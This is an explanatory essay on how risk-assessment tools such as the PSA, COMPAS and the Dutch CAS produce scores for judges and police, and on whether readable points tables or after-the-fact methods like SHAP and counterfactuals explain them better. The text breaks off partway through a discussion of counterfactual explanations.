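# Explaining algorithmic risk scores to police officers and judges, and testing whether the explanations help

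## Risk scores, the officials who receive them, and the kinds of explanation

A risk score is a number or category that expresses how likely a future event is, such as a defendant missing a court date or a burglary happening on a particular block next week. A risk-assessment tool is the procedure that produces the score, usually from a short list of recorded facts such as age and criminal record. American courts consult these tools when they decide on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Police forces apply similar statistical methods to past crime reports to direct patrols, a practice called predictive policing.

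In almost all of these settings, a person still makes the decision. A judge reads the score and sets the terms of release; a police planner reads a map and assigns officers. Each must decide how much weight to give the score, and may later have to justify the decision to a defendant, a superior or a higher court. Citing a score of 5 does little to justify a decision if nobody in the room knows how the tool produced it.

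Officials also cannot assume that somebody else has checked the tool. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that inspectors found several faults in Oxrec, which Dutch probation staff used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The formulas for convicted people and for suspects had been swapped since 2018. The tool also did not count drug use properly, left out serious psychological problems, and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases it put the risk too low. An explanation beside each score might have helped a probation officer notice that a client's heavy drug use added too little to the total. But the officer might also have accepted the explanation along with the score, which is roughly the habit that Cynthia Liem, a professor at Delft, warned of in the same report.

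### Three tools

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores defendants between arrest and trial, and its scoring formula is public. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the project that helps courts use the tool, names the philanthropy Arnold Ventures as the developer and lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users. The page reports that the tool was developed using about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, but an earlier fact sheet, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), gave 1.5 million cases. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, the developers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to whole numbers.

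Nine factors go in:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest
- any prior misdemeanour (lesser) conviction
- any prior felony (serious) conviction
- any prior violent conviction
- any failure to appear in court in the past two years
- any older failure to appear
- any prior sentence to incarceration

Court or pretrial staff usually look these factors up in local databases, and software calculates three results. The failure-to-appear score and the new-criminal-arrest score each run from 1 to 6, with 6 the highest risk. The third result is a "violence flag", which is present if the defendant has an elevated chance of arrest for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge the three into one number and requires them to print the result for every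 factor on each report. The judge, the prosecution, the defence lawyer and the defendant should all receive the scores. The judge then decides whether to release the defendant, and on what conditions, or to order detention.

A second instrument, the release conditions matrix, links the scores to that decision. It is a grid with one score along each side and a release level in each cell, plus a list of the conditions for each level. Local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and jail staff write the matrix together, so it is local policy, unlike the PSA formula, which is national. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises these committees to leave detention out of the grid, because federal and state law determine who is eligible for detention and the matrix applies only after a judge has decided on release. Not every jurisdiction follows this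 advice, as the example below shows.

Most public argument has been about COMPAS, but outsiders know much less about it. Equivant (formerly Northpointe), the private company that sells it, has released only limited documentation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, criminal risk tools typically use age, criminal history, pending charges, employment status and vocational background to produce a probability, which someone must then divide into categories such as low and high. Judges have seen COMPAS scores at sentencing, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) a Wisconsin defendant objected that he could not examine the formula behind his. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the calculation arrived at something close to a simple weighted sum. If they are right, COMPAS is hard to explain because Equivant keeps the formula private, not because the formula is too complicated for a judge to follow,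 and the two problems need different remedies.

The Dutch Crime Anticipation System (CAS) forecast where crime would occur and did not score people. The Amsterdam police developed it in 2014 (Rienks and Schuilenburg, 2020), and the national police phased it out from December 2025. The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register describes how it worked (*Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, 2025). The software divided a police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted the incidents of a given crime in or around it over a 12-week period, and the known suspects of that crime who lived nearby. A logistic regression used these counts to estimate the probability of an incident in the near future. The output was a map of the squares and hours with raised risk, for up to four types of crime.

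Staff at a team's information hub handled that map before patrol officers did. They combined it with other police information and wrote a recommendation on where to send people. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), a set of written questions from the Dutch lower house, the justice minister replied that a check on an individual needed its own legal basis and could not rest on a risk score alone. The minister also conceded that the exact operational value of CAS had remained unclear, and said the police had decided that fixing its shortcomings was not worth the effort.

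### One defendant, worked through

Take a 22-year-old whom police arrest for a non-violent offence. Another charge is already pending. The record shows one misdemeanour conviction, also non-violent and without a jail sentence, and one missed court date in the past two years. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for the new-criminal-arrest score:

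| Factor | Possible points | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 2 if 22 or younger | 2 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 0 |
| Failure to appear in past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 |
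| **Total** | **13** | **7** |

A conversion table then maps the total onto the six-point scale. A total of 0 converts to a score of 1, 1–2 to 2, 3–4 to 3, 5–6 to 4, 7–8 to 5, and 9–13 to 6. This defendant's 7 points convert to a score of 5.

The failure-to-appear score has its own weights. The pending charge adds 1 point, the prior conviction 1 and the recent missed court date 2, and the total of 4 points converts to a score of 4. For the violence flag, the pending charge and the conviction add 1 point each, which is below the 4 points needed to trigger it.

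The release conditions for a defendant who scores a 4 and a 5 depend on the county. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* puts the defendant in Release Level 3, the highest, with a weekly check-in. The *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, and the county's Probation Department, puts the defendant in the middle of three levels, with check-ins by phone. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the defendant in level 4 of 5, release with intensive supervision.

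New Orleans also raises the level by one when the violence flag is on. If the same defendant's current charge were violent, it would add 2 points, the flag would turn on, and the defendant would move to level 5, where the recommendation becomes a detention hearing. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* advises against both the automatic increase (a "bump-up") and including detention in the grid.

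The same score also means different things in different places. Boone County prints "74% Likely Arrest-Free" beside a new-criminal-arrest score of 5, while Calaveras County prints 55% beside the same score. Neither figure is the probability for this 22-year-old. Multnomah County, Oregon, said in a 2026 report on its own use of the PSA that the tool predicts patterns among groups of people whom courts released in the past, not one person's actual probability of missing court or being arrested again.

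### What can count as an explanation

An explanation of the whole model describes how it turns any set of inputs into an output. An explanation of one output tells the reader why a particular defendant got a 5, or why a particular map square was flagged on Thursday night. With the PSA the two are nearly the same, since the middle column of the table above gives the general rule and the right-hand column applies it. With CAS they were different. An earlier ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer quotes the Dutch justice inspectorate, which read the source code in 2021 and found it clear. According to the minister, Amnesty International complained that it was unclear how the system arrived at particular predictions. The inspectorate and Amnesty could both be right, because readable code does not by itself tell an officer why a particular square was flagged.

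An explanation also depends on what counts as part of the model. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, treated the PSA and the local matrix as a single system when they generated explanations for judges, because the two together produce the recommendation. An explanation of the score alone leaves out why a 5 leads to weekly check-ins in Missouri and phone calls in California.

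Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, sort the technical methods into two families. One consists of interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. The other consists of post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has computed its output. A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model really did. In practice officials may meet five forms:

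- A readable formula is the calculation itself, such as the points table above.
- A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the score: here the pending charge accounts for three of the seven points, though for a complex model a separate method has to estimate the shares.
- A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output, for example that at 23 this defendant would have scored a 4.
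- An explanation by similar cases shows past defendants with much the same facts and what happened to them.
- A stated confidence tells the reader how sure the tool is of its output, as a probability or a margin of error.

The counterfactual about age shows that the defendant barely scored a 5, which the attribution does not show. Seven points is the bottom of the band for a 5, so removing any one of the four facts that added points would lower the score. One birthday would move the defendant down a release level in Boone and Calaveras, but not in New Orleans, where a 4 and a 5 fall in the same level. A judge who knows this might treat the 5 as borderline. Experiments are needed to test whether judges do read counterfactuals this way.

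### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that researchers build most explanation methods without a particular user in mind. Their list of users includes "action-takers", who act on a model's output, and the people affected by those actions. Action-takers have to decide whether to believe a given prediction, and the paper illustrates why this is hard with a model that picks homes for lead inspection. If 5% of homes have a lead hazard and 30% of the model's picks turn out to have one, the model does six times better than random inspection but is still wrong about 70% of its picks. An explanation would be useful if it helped the inspector tell which picks to doubt.

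A patrol officer needs to know what to do on arrival. A forecast of "raised burglary risk, 18:00 to 22:00" for a map square gives the officer a place and a time. Knowing the reason for the forecast would also help the officer decide what to look for. After a run of recent break-ins, the officer would pay attention to doors and windows. A count of known suspects living nearby would call for a different response, and might lead the officer to treat residents as suspects. The officer also needs to know what the forecast does not justify, such as stopping a passer-by for being in that square.

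A police analyst, like the staff in the Dutch information hubs, has more time and a different task, which is to judge whether the forecast is believable before anyone acts on it. That takes some knowledge of the data. CAS drew its crime history mainly from reports by the public, so a square with few recorded crimes could have little crime or few people willing to call the police, according to the Algorithm Register.

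A judge must decide whether to follow the recommendation or depart from it, which is called an override. Knowing what the score includes and what it leaves out helps with this decision. The PSA already counts missed court dates, so a judge who sets stricter conditions because of one counts it twice. The PSA does not include employment, housing, family ties or the strength of the evidence, all of which a judge may weigh.

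The defence lawyer reads the same sheet to find mistakes and grounds for contesting the score, its inputs or its use. The exact definition of a factor can change the score. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's 2016 sheet worded the third factor as a charge pending at the time of the *offence*. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Scoring Manual 2022 Edition* (2022) clarifies that staff should score it at the time of *arrest*. If prosecutors had filed the other charge between those two dates, the wording alone would decide whether three points are added, and so whether the example defendant scores 5 or 3. A lawyer can find this only if the report shows the factors. Defendants may want to know what they could do differently, and the counterfactual about age doesn't help them with that because they cannot change their age.

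An appeal court reviews the case months later with only the record. It needs to know which score the judge had, how the judge interpreted it, and whether reasons other than the score support the decision, but it does not need help predicting anything. If the complaint is against the tool itself, an explanation of one defendant's score is not enough, and the court also needs an explanation of the whole model.

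### Four views

People who agree that officials should not act on unexplained numbers disagree about what to give them. Some think a tool used for such serious decisions should be simple enough to read directly, so that its formula is the explanation. Others think complex models can be worth using, and that a separate method can explain their outputs well enough afterward. Lawyers more often consider an explanation adequate when a court can state it as a reason and the defendant can challenge it. A fourth group thinks explanations are the wrong thing to demand, and that a tool should be judged by how its use affects decisions and by validation, which compares its predictions with what later happened, overall and for each group.

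## The case for scores simple enough to read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants courts to stop using complex models rather than seek better explanations of them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that high-stakes decisions call for an interpretable model, whose formula is itself the explanation. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, turned this into a legal claim. Rudin and Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, propose that criminal courts presume in favour of "glass box" models, which people can read in full, and require the government to justify any departure. They do not argue that courts should use risk scores, only that any scores courts do use should be readable.

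Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. She counts COMPAS as secret but not complicated, so evidence about COMPAS doesn't always apply to complicated models.

### An imitation can be wrong about the original

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a simpler model built afterwards to imitate the complex one. If the imitation matched the original for every defendant, the court could use it instead. So as long as there is a reason to keep the complex model, the imitation must give a different result for some defendants. If the two agree 90% of the time, one defendant in ten receives an explanation whose result differs from the complex model's.

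A court could catch those cases by running both models and comparing the outputs, but that would not catch an imitation that gives the same output as the original for a different reason. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the American data Rudin has worked with, so an imitation might reproduce the scores quite well with a rule that someone is high risk because they are black. A judge or defendant who read that rule would wrongly believe that the tool uses race. Part of Rudin's remedy is to call these imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

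Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A statement about a single output can be true without imitating the model. For instance, it is exactly true of the PSA that the 22-year-old in the earlier example would have scored a 4 at age 23. Her objection to such statements is weaker. She says they leave out too much to be useful, partly because judges have to combine a score with facts the tool does not use. COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current charge, so judges must add it themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. A readable formula would show them that the charge's seriousness is not included.

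### Errors that nobody can check

Criminal records contain mistakes, and so do the forms that staff fill in from them. Rudin describes COMPAS as needing more than 130 inputs and supposes that staff mistype 1% of them. At that rate, if the mistakes are independent, about three in four forms would contain at least one.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company equivant objects that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern a defendant's needs, such as treatment, and do not enter the risk score. This correction seems fair. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, list the items that the documentation assigns to each score, which come to 26, plus two ages. With 28 inputs, the same 1% error rate would put at least one error in about one form in four, compared with about one in twelve for the PSA's nine factors. The argument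 still holds, though the gap is smaller than with 137 inputs.

A defendant's ability to challenge an error matters more than how often errors occur. Glenn Rodríguez lost a bid for parole after someone entered wrong information into his COMPAS form. He discovered the mistake only afterwards and could not get the decision changed, because without the formula he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. With a points table like the PSA's, he could have recalculated the score himself and seen whether the mistake changed it.

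Rudin and colleagues also looked for errors from the outside, using records from Broward County, Florida. They found people with long or serious criminal records and very low scores. One man, whose history included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery, had received a 1, the lowest score. By their reading of the documentation, nothing could lower such a person's score that far, so they suspect that staff entered information incorrectly or left some out, but they could not confirm this.

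A short formula does not prevent errors, though. The same paper describes a California defendant with a long record whom a court released after somebody mistyped his criminal history into a very simple scoring system. He killed a bystander before his trial. One wrong entry can do more damage in a short table because each line accounts for more of the total, but someone who checks the table can find the error.

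### Fitting a points table to data

People have written points tables for parole since the 1920s, choosing the factors and weights by hand or by rounding the output of a regression. The PSA seems to have got its weights by rounding. Rudin's group prefers to have a computer search directly for the best table, using a method called RiskSLIM. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes using it on court data.

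They first turned each fact into a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "aged 31 or under?" or "three or more prior arrests?". A standard regression then cut these down to a shortlist, usually of 12 to 20 questions. RiskSLIM then looked for the whole-number points $b_j$ that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\right)+\lambda\times(\text{number of questions with non-zero points})$$

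Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer to question $j$ is yes for person $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 if that person reoffended and −1 if not. The first part grows when the table gives high totals to people who did not reoffend or low totals to people who did. The second part adds $\lambda$ for each line in the table, so a line stays only if it lowers the first part by more than $\lambda$.

Restricting the points to whole numbers makes the best scoring table hard to find. With 15 questions and points from −5 to 5, there are about four quadrillion possible tables. RiskSLIM rules out large groups of tables without trying each one, by proving that none of them can beat the best table found so far. It also gives a limit on how far its answer could be from the optimum.

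The resulting scoring tables are very short. To predict a new charge within two years, the Broward table gives one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more prior misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the past three years. The Kentucky table gives one point each for reaching two, three and five prior arrests. In both tables, totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to probabilities of about 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%.

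The 22-year-old from the PSA example would get 2 points in Broward, assuming the pending charge is less than three years old, which means a 50% risk. In Kentucky, where the count covers only arrests that led to a conviction, the same person would get no points and a 12% risk. Part of the difference comes from what the tables predict, since Wang and colleagues counted any new charge in Broward but only new charges that ended in conviction in Kentucky. The Kentucky table also ignores age, so a 22-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same arrests get the same score. A judge who thinks age matters can see this omission by reading the table.

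### Whether simple models predict as well

Garrett and Rudin call it a myth that courts must choose between a score they can understand and one that predicts well. *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) summarises their argument as being that complex models do no better than simple ones in criminal law.

The best-known evidence is a comparison that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published in *Science Advances* in January 2018. Using the Broward records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected, they found that a model with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Rudin reports a similar result for three rules, which a computer also learned from Broward data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with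 more than three. (The first rule treats men and women differently, which is the kind of thing a readable model makes easy to notice and object to.)

Results from Broward deserve some caution. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in ProPublica's files on two-year recidivism, which many later studies used. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn against using the data as a benchmark without considering how criminal justice records are produced. equivant also complained that Dressel and Farid had no validation sample from outside Broward.

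Wang and colleagues did have data from elsewhere. They compared models on 1,954 people in Broward and on 250,778 records from Kentucky, for six types of crime over six months and two years. Their measure was the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model 1. These are their results for any new offence within two years:

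| Model | What there is to read | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Hundreds of combined decision trees | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Explainable boosting machine | A chart for each input | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Additive stumps | A long list of weighted yes-or-no questions | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| RiskSLIM | A three-line points table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| PSA, new-criminal-arrest score | A seven-line points table | 0.605 | 0.711 |
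| COMPAS, general score | Formula not published | 0.631 | no data |

In Broward the sample is small and results varied by about 0.02 between test portions, so most of these gaps could be noise. In Kentucky results varied by only about 0.004. The best interpretable model there trails the best complex one by 0.008, which Wang and colleagues reasonably call approximately equal, but the three-line points table trails by 0.051. Boosted trees would order about 76 pairs in 100 correctly, and the points table about 71. Rudin's accuracy claim holds for models that a specialist can inspect chart by chart, but for a table short enough to fit on an index card, it roughly held in Broward and failed in Kentucky.

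RiskSLIM did not clearly beat the older way of making tables either. In Kentucky it matched the PSA over two years and did better over six months (0.737 against 0.718). The PSA was at some disadvantage, because its developers designed it to predict arrests before trial, and Wang and colleagues tested it on convictions over a fixed period.

The comparison with COMPAS has a similar problem, close to the one equivant raised. The Broward models were trained on Broward defendants, while COMPAS was developed elsewhere and seems to have been designed for people on parole. When Wang and colleagues trained their models in Kentucky and tested them in Broward, the scores for the same task fell to between 0.568 and 0.619. All the models, simple and complex, scored below COMPAS's 0.631. Some of the drop arises because the two states' records define offences differently. Still, much of the local models'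 advantage over COMPAS may come from being trained on local data. Wang and colleagues conclude that each place should fit its own model and update it.

More recent evidence changes little here. In a 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods mixed, and cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. They found only one case of advanced machine learning in use for this purpose, a model at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines many decision trees. So the complicated black boxes that Rudin opposes are mostly tools that courts might buy in future, while the tools courts have now are black boxes mostly because they are secret.

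Rudin suggests that simple models do so well because many different models fit limited, noisy data almost equally well, and the larger that set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. She calls it the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. Her argument is a reason to look for a simple model in each case, but it doesn't guarantee finding one.

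### What COMPAS computes

In 2016 ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. Part of its evidence was a regression showing that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues think the regression was flawed because it assumed that scores fall steadily with age. If the real relationship is curved, a straight line is off by different amounts at different ages. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, so the regression could have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

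To test this, they started from the published description, in which the score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, and only the two ages can lower it. Someone arrested for the first time, with nothing else that raises the score, should then have the lowest possible score for their age. These lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age, but the line bent at two points. Each extra year took about 0.056 off the raw general score up to age 33, 0.032 from there to 50, and 0.021 after that. Earlier reconstructions were close to a simple weighted sum. This one keeps the sum but gives each extra year less effect at older ages.

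The researchers then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the rest of the score. Adding race to their best method reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506, and they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Criminal history did not explain the rest of the score well either, which is odd for a tool of this kind. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use, and they fitted the age curve for the general score to data from 100 people. They present the reconstruction as a conjecture that only the company could verify.

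The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in 2020 with invited commentaries, including one by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza for Northpointe. Rudin's group replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). If the formula were public, anyone could settle the question about age in minutes. Even if Rudin and colleagues are wrong about the age curve, they may be right that outsiders should not have to guess at it. ProPublica's supporters and critics have equal reason to want the formula. These points are not objections to a complicated model whose code is public.

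### Richer data and forecasts of places

Rudin makes her accuracy claim most firmly for structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and counts of convictions. She extends it to images, and reports that interpretable networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less hopeful about richer data. They say machine learning brings its largest gains with sound, video and text, while criminal risk tools typically have only a few simple inputs. A forecast of where crime will happen could use either kind of data, from a few counts per map square to years of calls, weather, events and street layout. The Kentucky results give some support to the worry that simple models lose accuracy when there is more data to draw on. With the larger dataset, boosted trees came first among the complex models on all twelve prediction tasks, though the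 best interpretable model was never more than 0.015 behind.

The figures above are all about people, and they don't show what would happen with places. The closest example in Rudin's own work is a project to predict electrical failures, including manhole fires and explosions, across New York City. The records were messy and went back to the 1890s. Rudin reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, and that the real improvements came from reading the models, noticing faults in the data and fixing them. The same could easily be true of police records, which also have many faults, but this is one engineer's experience on a single project about electrical cables.

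Simple forecasts of crime by place exist. One of them, the Dutch CAS, was a logistic regression on a handful of counts, but the police dropped it despite its simplicity.

### Trade secrets

Vendors say they cannot sell software they have to publish. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* describes a similar argument from Levey and Hagemann, who oppose disclosure rules. They argue that such rules would undermine intellectual property and competition, and would achieve little because machine learning is opaque by nature. Some courts have accepted the commercial argument. Garrett and Rudin cite a Pennsylvania appeal court that refused independent scientists access to DNA-analysis software on the ground that nobody could market it if it were free. But a federal judge in New York ordered the city's medical examiner to disclose the code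 of a similar program. Problems with its accuracy came to light, and the program went out of use.

Rudin admits that the profit motive is an obstacle and sees no way past it except policy. For risk scores, she thinks the public loses little by removing the profit motive, because academics and foundations will build the models without charging a licence fee, as the PSA suggests. A government could also pay a developer once and publish the result. Vendors sometimes also argue that a public formula invites people to game it. Rudin replies that gaming a well-made score should mean improving the thing it measures. Defendants who attend every hearing to lower their PSA score, for example, are doing what the court wants.

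Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only make sellers report how well interpretable models do on the same task. The stronger rule depends on what counts as equal. In Kentucky, an explainable boosting machine would probably count as equal to boosted trees, but the three-line table probably would not. A regulator would have to decide how much accuracy a court should give up for a formula that fits on one page, and Rudin's claim that there is no trade-off doesn't help with that decision.

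### Readable by whom

The interpretable models that keep nearly all the accuracy are hard for a judge to read. The explainable boosting machine produces a separate chart for each of dozens of inputs. The additive-stumps model for Kentucky has 28 yes-or-no questions with weights such as 0.3874 and 0.0162, which no judge will add up in court. Rudin herself says that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. The PSA's nine factors are just within that limit, but the most accurate interpretable models exceed it. An expert for the defence could still examine how those models work, which may be enough for finding errors.

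Rudin answers that interpretability depends on the user and the field, so anyone building a tool for judges should design it to suit them. Wang and colleagues see a further benefit when the tool is a short points table, because a judge can then adjust the score for facts the tool does not have. In their example, a judge subtracts three points for drug treatment to offset four points for past drug arrests. The subtraction is easy, but the judge would be guessing at the three points and combining them with points derived from thousands of past cases.

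## The case for explaining complex models after the fact

A short points table may be enough for a court, but some police forecasts use far more data than a table can hold. Khalfa, Theinert and Hardyns (2025), in *Comparing XAI techniques for interpreting short-term burglary predictions at micro-places*, used a large set of decision trees to predict weekly burglaries in Ghent, Belgium. The model had 76 inputs for each 200-metre square, including past burglaries, street layout, land use, incomes and the weather. Each week, the 5% of the area that the model rated riskiest contained about 21% of the squares where burglaries then took place. They cite earlier studies in which complex models forecast burglary, robbery and theft better than simpler ones. Nobody can read such a model in full, so a police force that adopts one must explain its outputs by a separate method or leave them unexplained.

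In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (2025), Zocholl, Stampouli and two colleagues at Europol, the EU's police agency, argue for explaining complex models after the fact. They acknowledge that no known method guarantees a full account of how a model works. They also acknowledge that a convincing explanation can lead officers to follow a wrong output (automation bias), or to accept it because it fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). But they think that using no explanations carries larger risks, because AI outputs already inform more and more police decisions, whether or not anybody explains them.

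The article doesn't measure either risk, so this is a judgement by people who know police work. The argument is most convincing when the alternative is the same complex tool with no explanation. It isn't a reason to prefer the complex tool if a readable one would do the job equally well, which Zocholl and colleagues accept happens with simpler tasks. Their examples come from image recognition, where short formulas don't work at all. In one, software mistook a banana for a handgun, and a heatmap showed which parts of the picture had led to the mistake. In another, a detector of faked images might learn to rely on file size and format because the fakes in its training data happened to differ from the real images in those respects. It would score well on similar data and fail elsewhere, and an explanation could reveal why.

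The same kind of check is useful with police records. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe systems that flag police officers at risk of misconduct so that their department can offer training or counselling. Investigators often decide long after an incident whether an officer's conduct was justified. If developers train the model on the finished case file, it can learn from a decision that won't be available when it makes real predictions. An explanation that ranks "case status" among the most important factors would alert them to the problem. For this purpose, the explanation only has to point to something a person can then check.

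Zocholl and colleagues also consider who gains from an explanation when police stop somebody because a camera system has matched their face. An innocent person would want to know the reason, which a fugitive already knows. They conclude that explanations are most useful for false alarms, and that more accurate systems need them less. This conclusion considers only the interests of the person affected. The police would also like to know why the system missed a fugitive, even though he won't complain.

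### Sharing out a score

The most common method of feature attribution in crime forecasting uses Shapley values, which in game theory divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between a person's score and the average score. The usual software for calculating Shapley values is SHAP.

Imagine turning over a defendant's facts one at a time, like cards. Before the first card, the best guess at the score is the average for some comparison group. Turning over "pending charge: yes" raises the guess. How much it rises may depend on which cards are already face up, so the method averages over every possible order:

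$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is a group of inputs that does not include input $i$. $v(S)$ is the average output when the inputs in $S$ have this defendant's values and the rest take values from people in the comparison group. The bracket is the change in that average when input $i$ is also set to the defendant's value. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The resulting shares always add up to the defendant's score minus the comparison group's average score.

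With a points table, the formula becomes very simple. The total is a sum with one term for each factor, so $v(S)$ is the defendant's own points for the factors in $S$ plus the average points for the others. Turning over factor $i$ swaps its average points $\bar p_i$ for the defendant's points $p_i$ and changes nothing else, whatever $S$ contains. Every bracket equals $p_i-\bar p_i$, and the fractions add up to 1, which leaves

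$$\phi_i=p_i-\bar p_i.$$

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the equivalent result for any weighted sum. The table below applies it to the 22-year-old whose PSA total was 7 points, using averages invented for illustration.

| Factor | Defendant's points | Average points | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 2 | 0.6 | +1.4 |
| Pending charge | 3 | 1.2 | +1.8 |
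| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Prior felony conviction | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Prior violent conviction | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Recent failure to appear | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4.2** | **+2.8** |

The clean record on felonies has a negative share because the average defendant has some points on that line. The shares also depend on the comparison group, so a judge who reads "+1.8" needs to know who is in it. If everyone in the group had a pending charge, its share would be zero, even though it still adds three points to this defendant's total. The simple result also holds only for the points total, not for the six-point score it is converted to, because one extra point may or may not move a defendant into the next band.

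Shapley values add little to a points table that the judge can already read. They are meant for models like the one in Ghent, which has no such table. They are hard to compute for that model because 76 inputs have more than $10^{22}$ combinations, compared with 128 for seven inputs. Software has to sample the combinations or use the model's structure to reduce the calculation. Khalfa and colleagues did the latter, using a version designed for decision trees.

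LIME, the other common method, creates many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they describe the model only for cases similar to that one.

### The nearest different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from what the affected person may want, which is to understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining how the model works internally. Someone whom a bank refuses a loan on an income of £30,000 would find it very useful to know that £45,000 would have been enough.

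The bank can also keep its formula private, which makes the proposal interesting for tools like COMPAS. In Glenn Rodríguez's parole case, the vendor could have rerun his form with the one wrong answer corrected and told him whether the mistake mattered, without publishing anything. But he would have had to trust that the vendor had used the real tool.

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the model $f$ fixed and search for an altered set of facts $x'$ that produces a chosen output $y'$ while staying as close as possible to the real facts $x$:

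$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The first term penalises an output that differs from the target, and the second penalises changes to the facts. The computer solves the problem repeatedly with increasing values of $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of fact $k$, meaning the typical distance between a person's value and the middle value. Dividing by it reduces the penalty for changing a fact on which people vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to give answers that are easier to state because they change only one or two facts.

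The answers depend heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a plain squared distance, the search produced an answer in which one student had a grade average of −1.6. With the distance above, the answers were sensible. One was that a black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 and been white.

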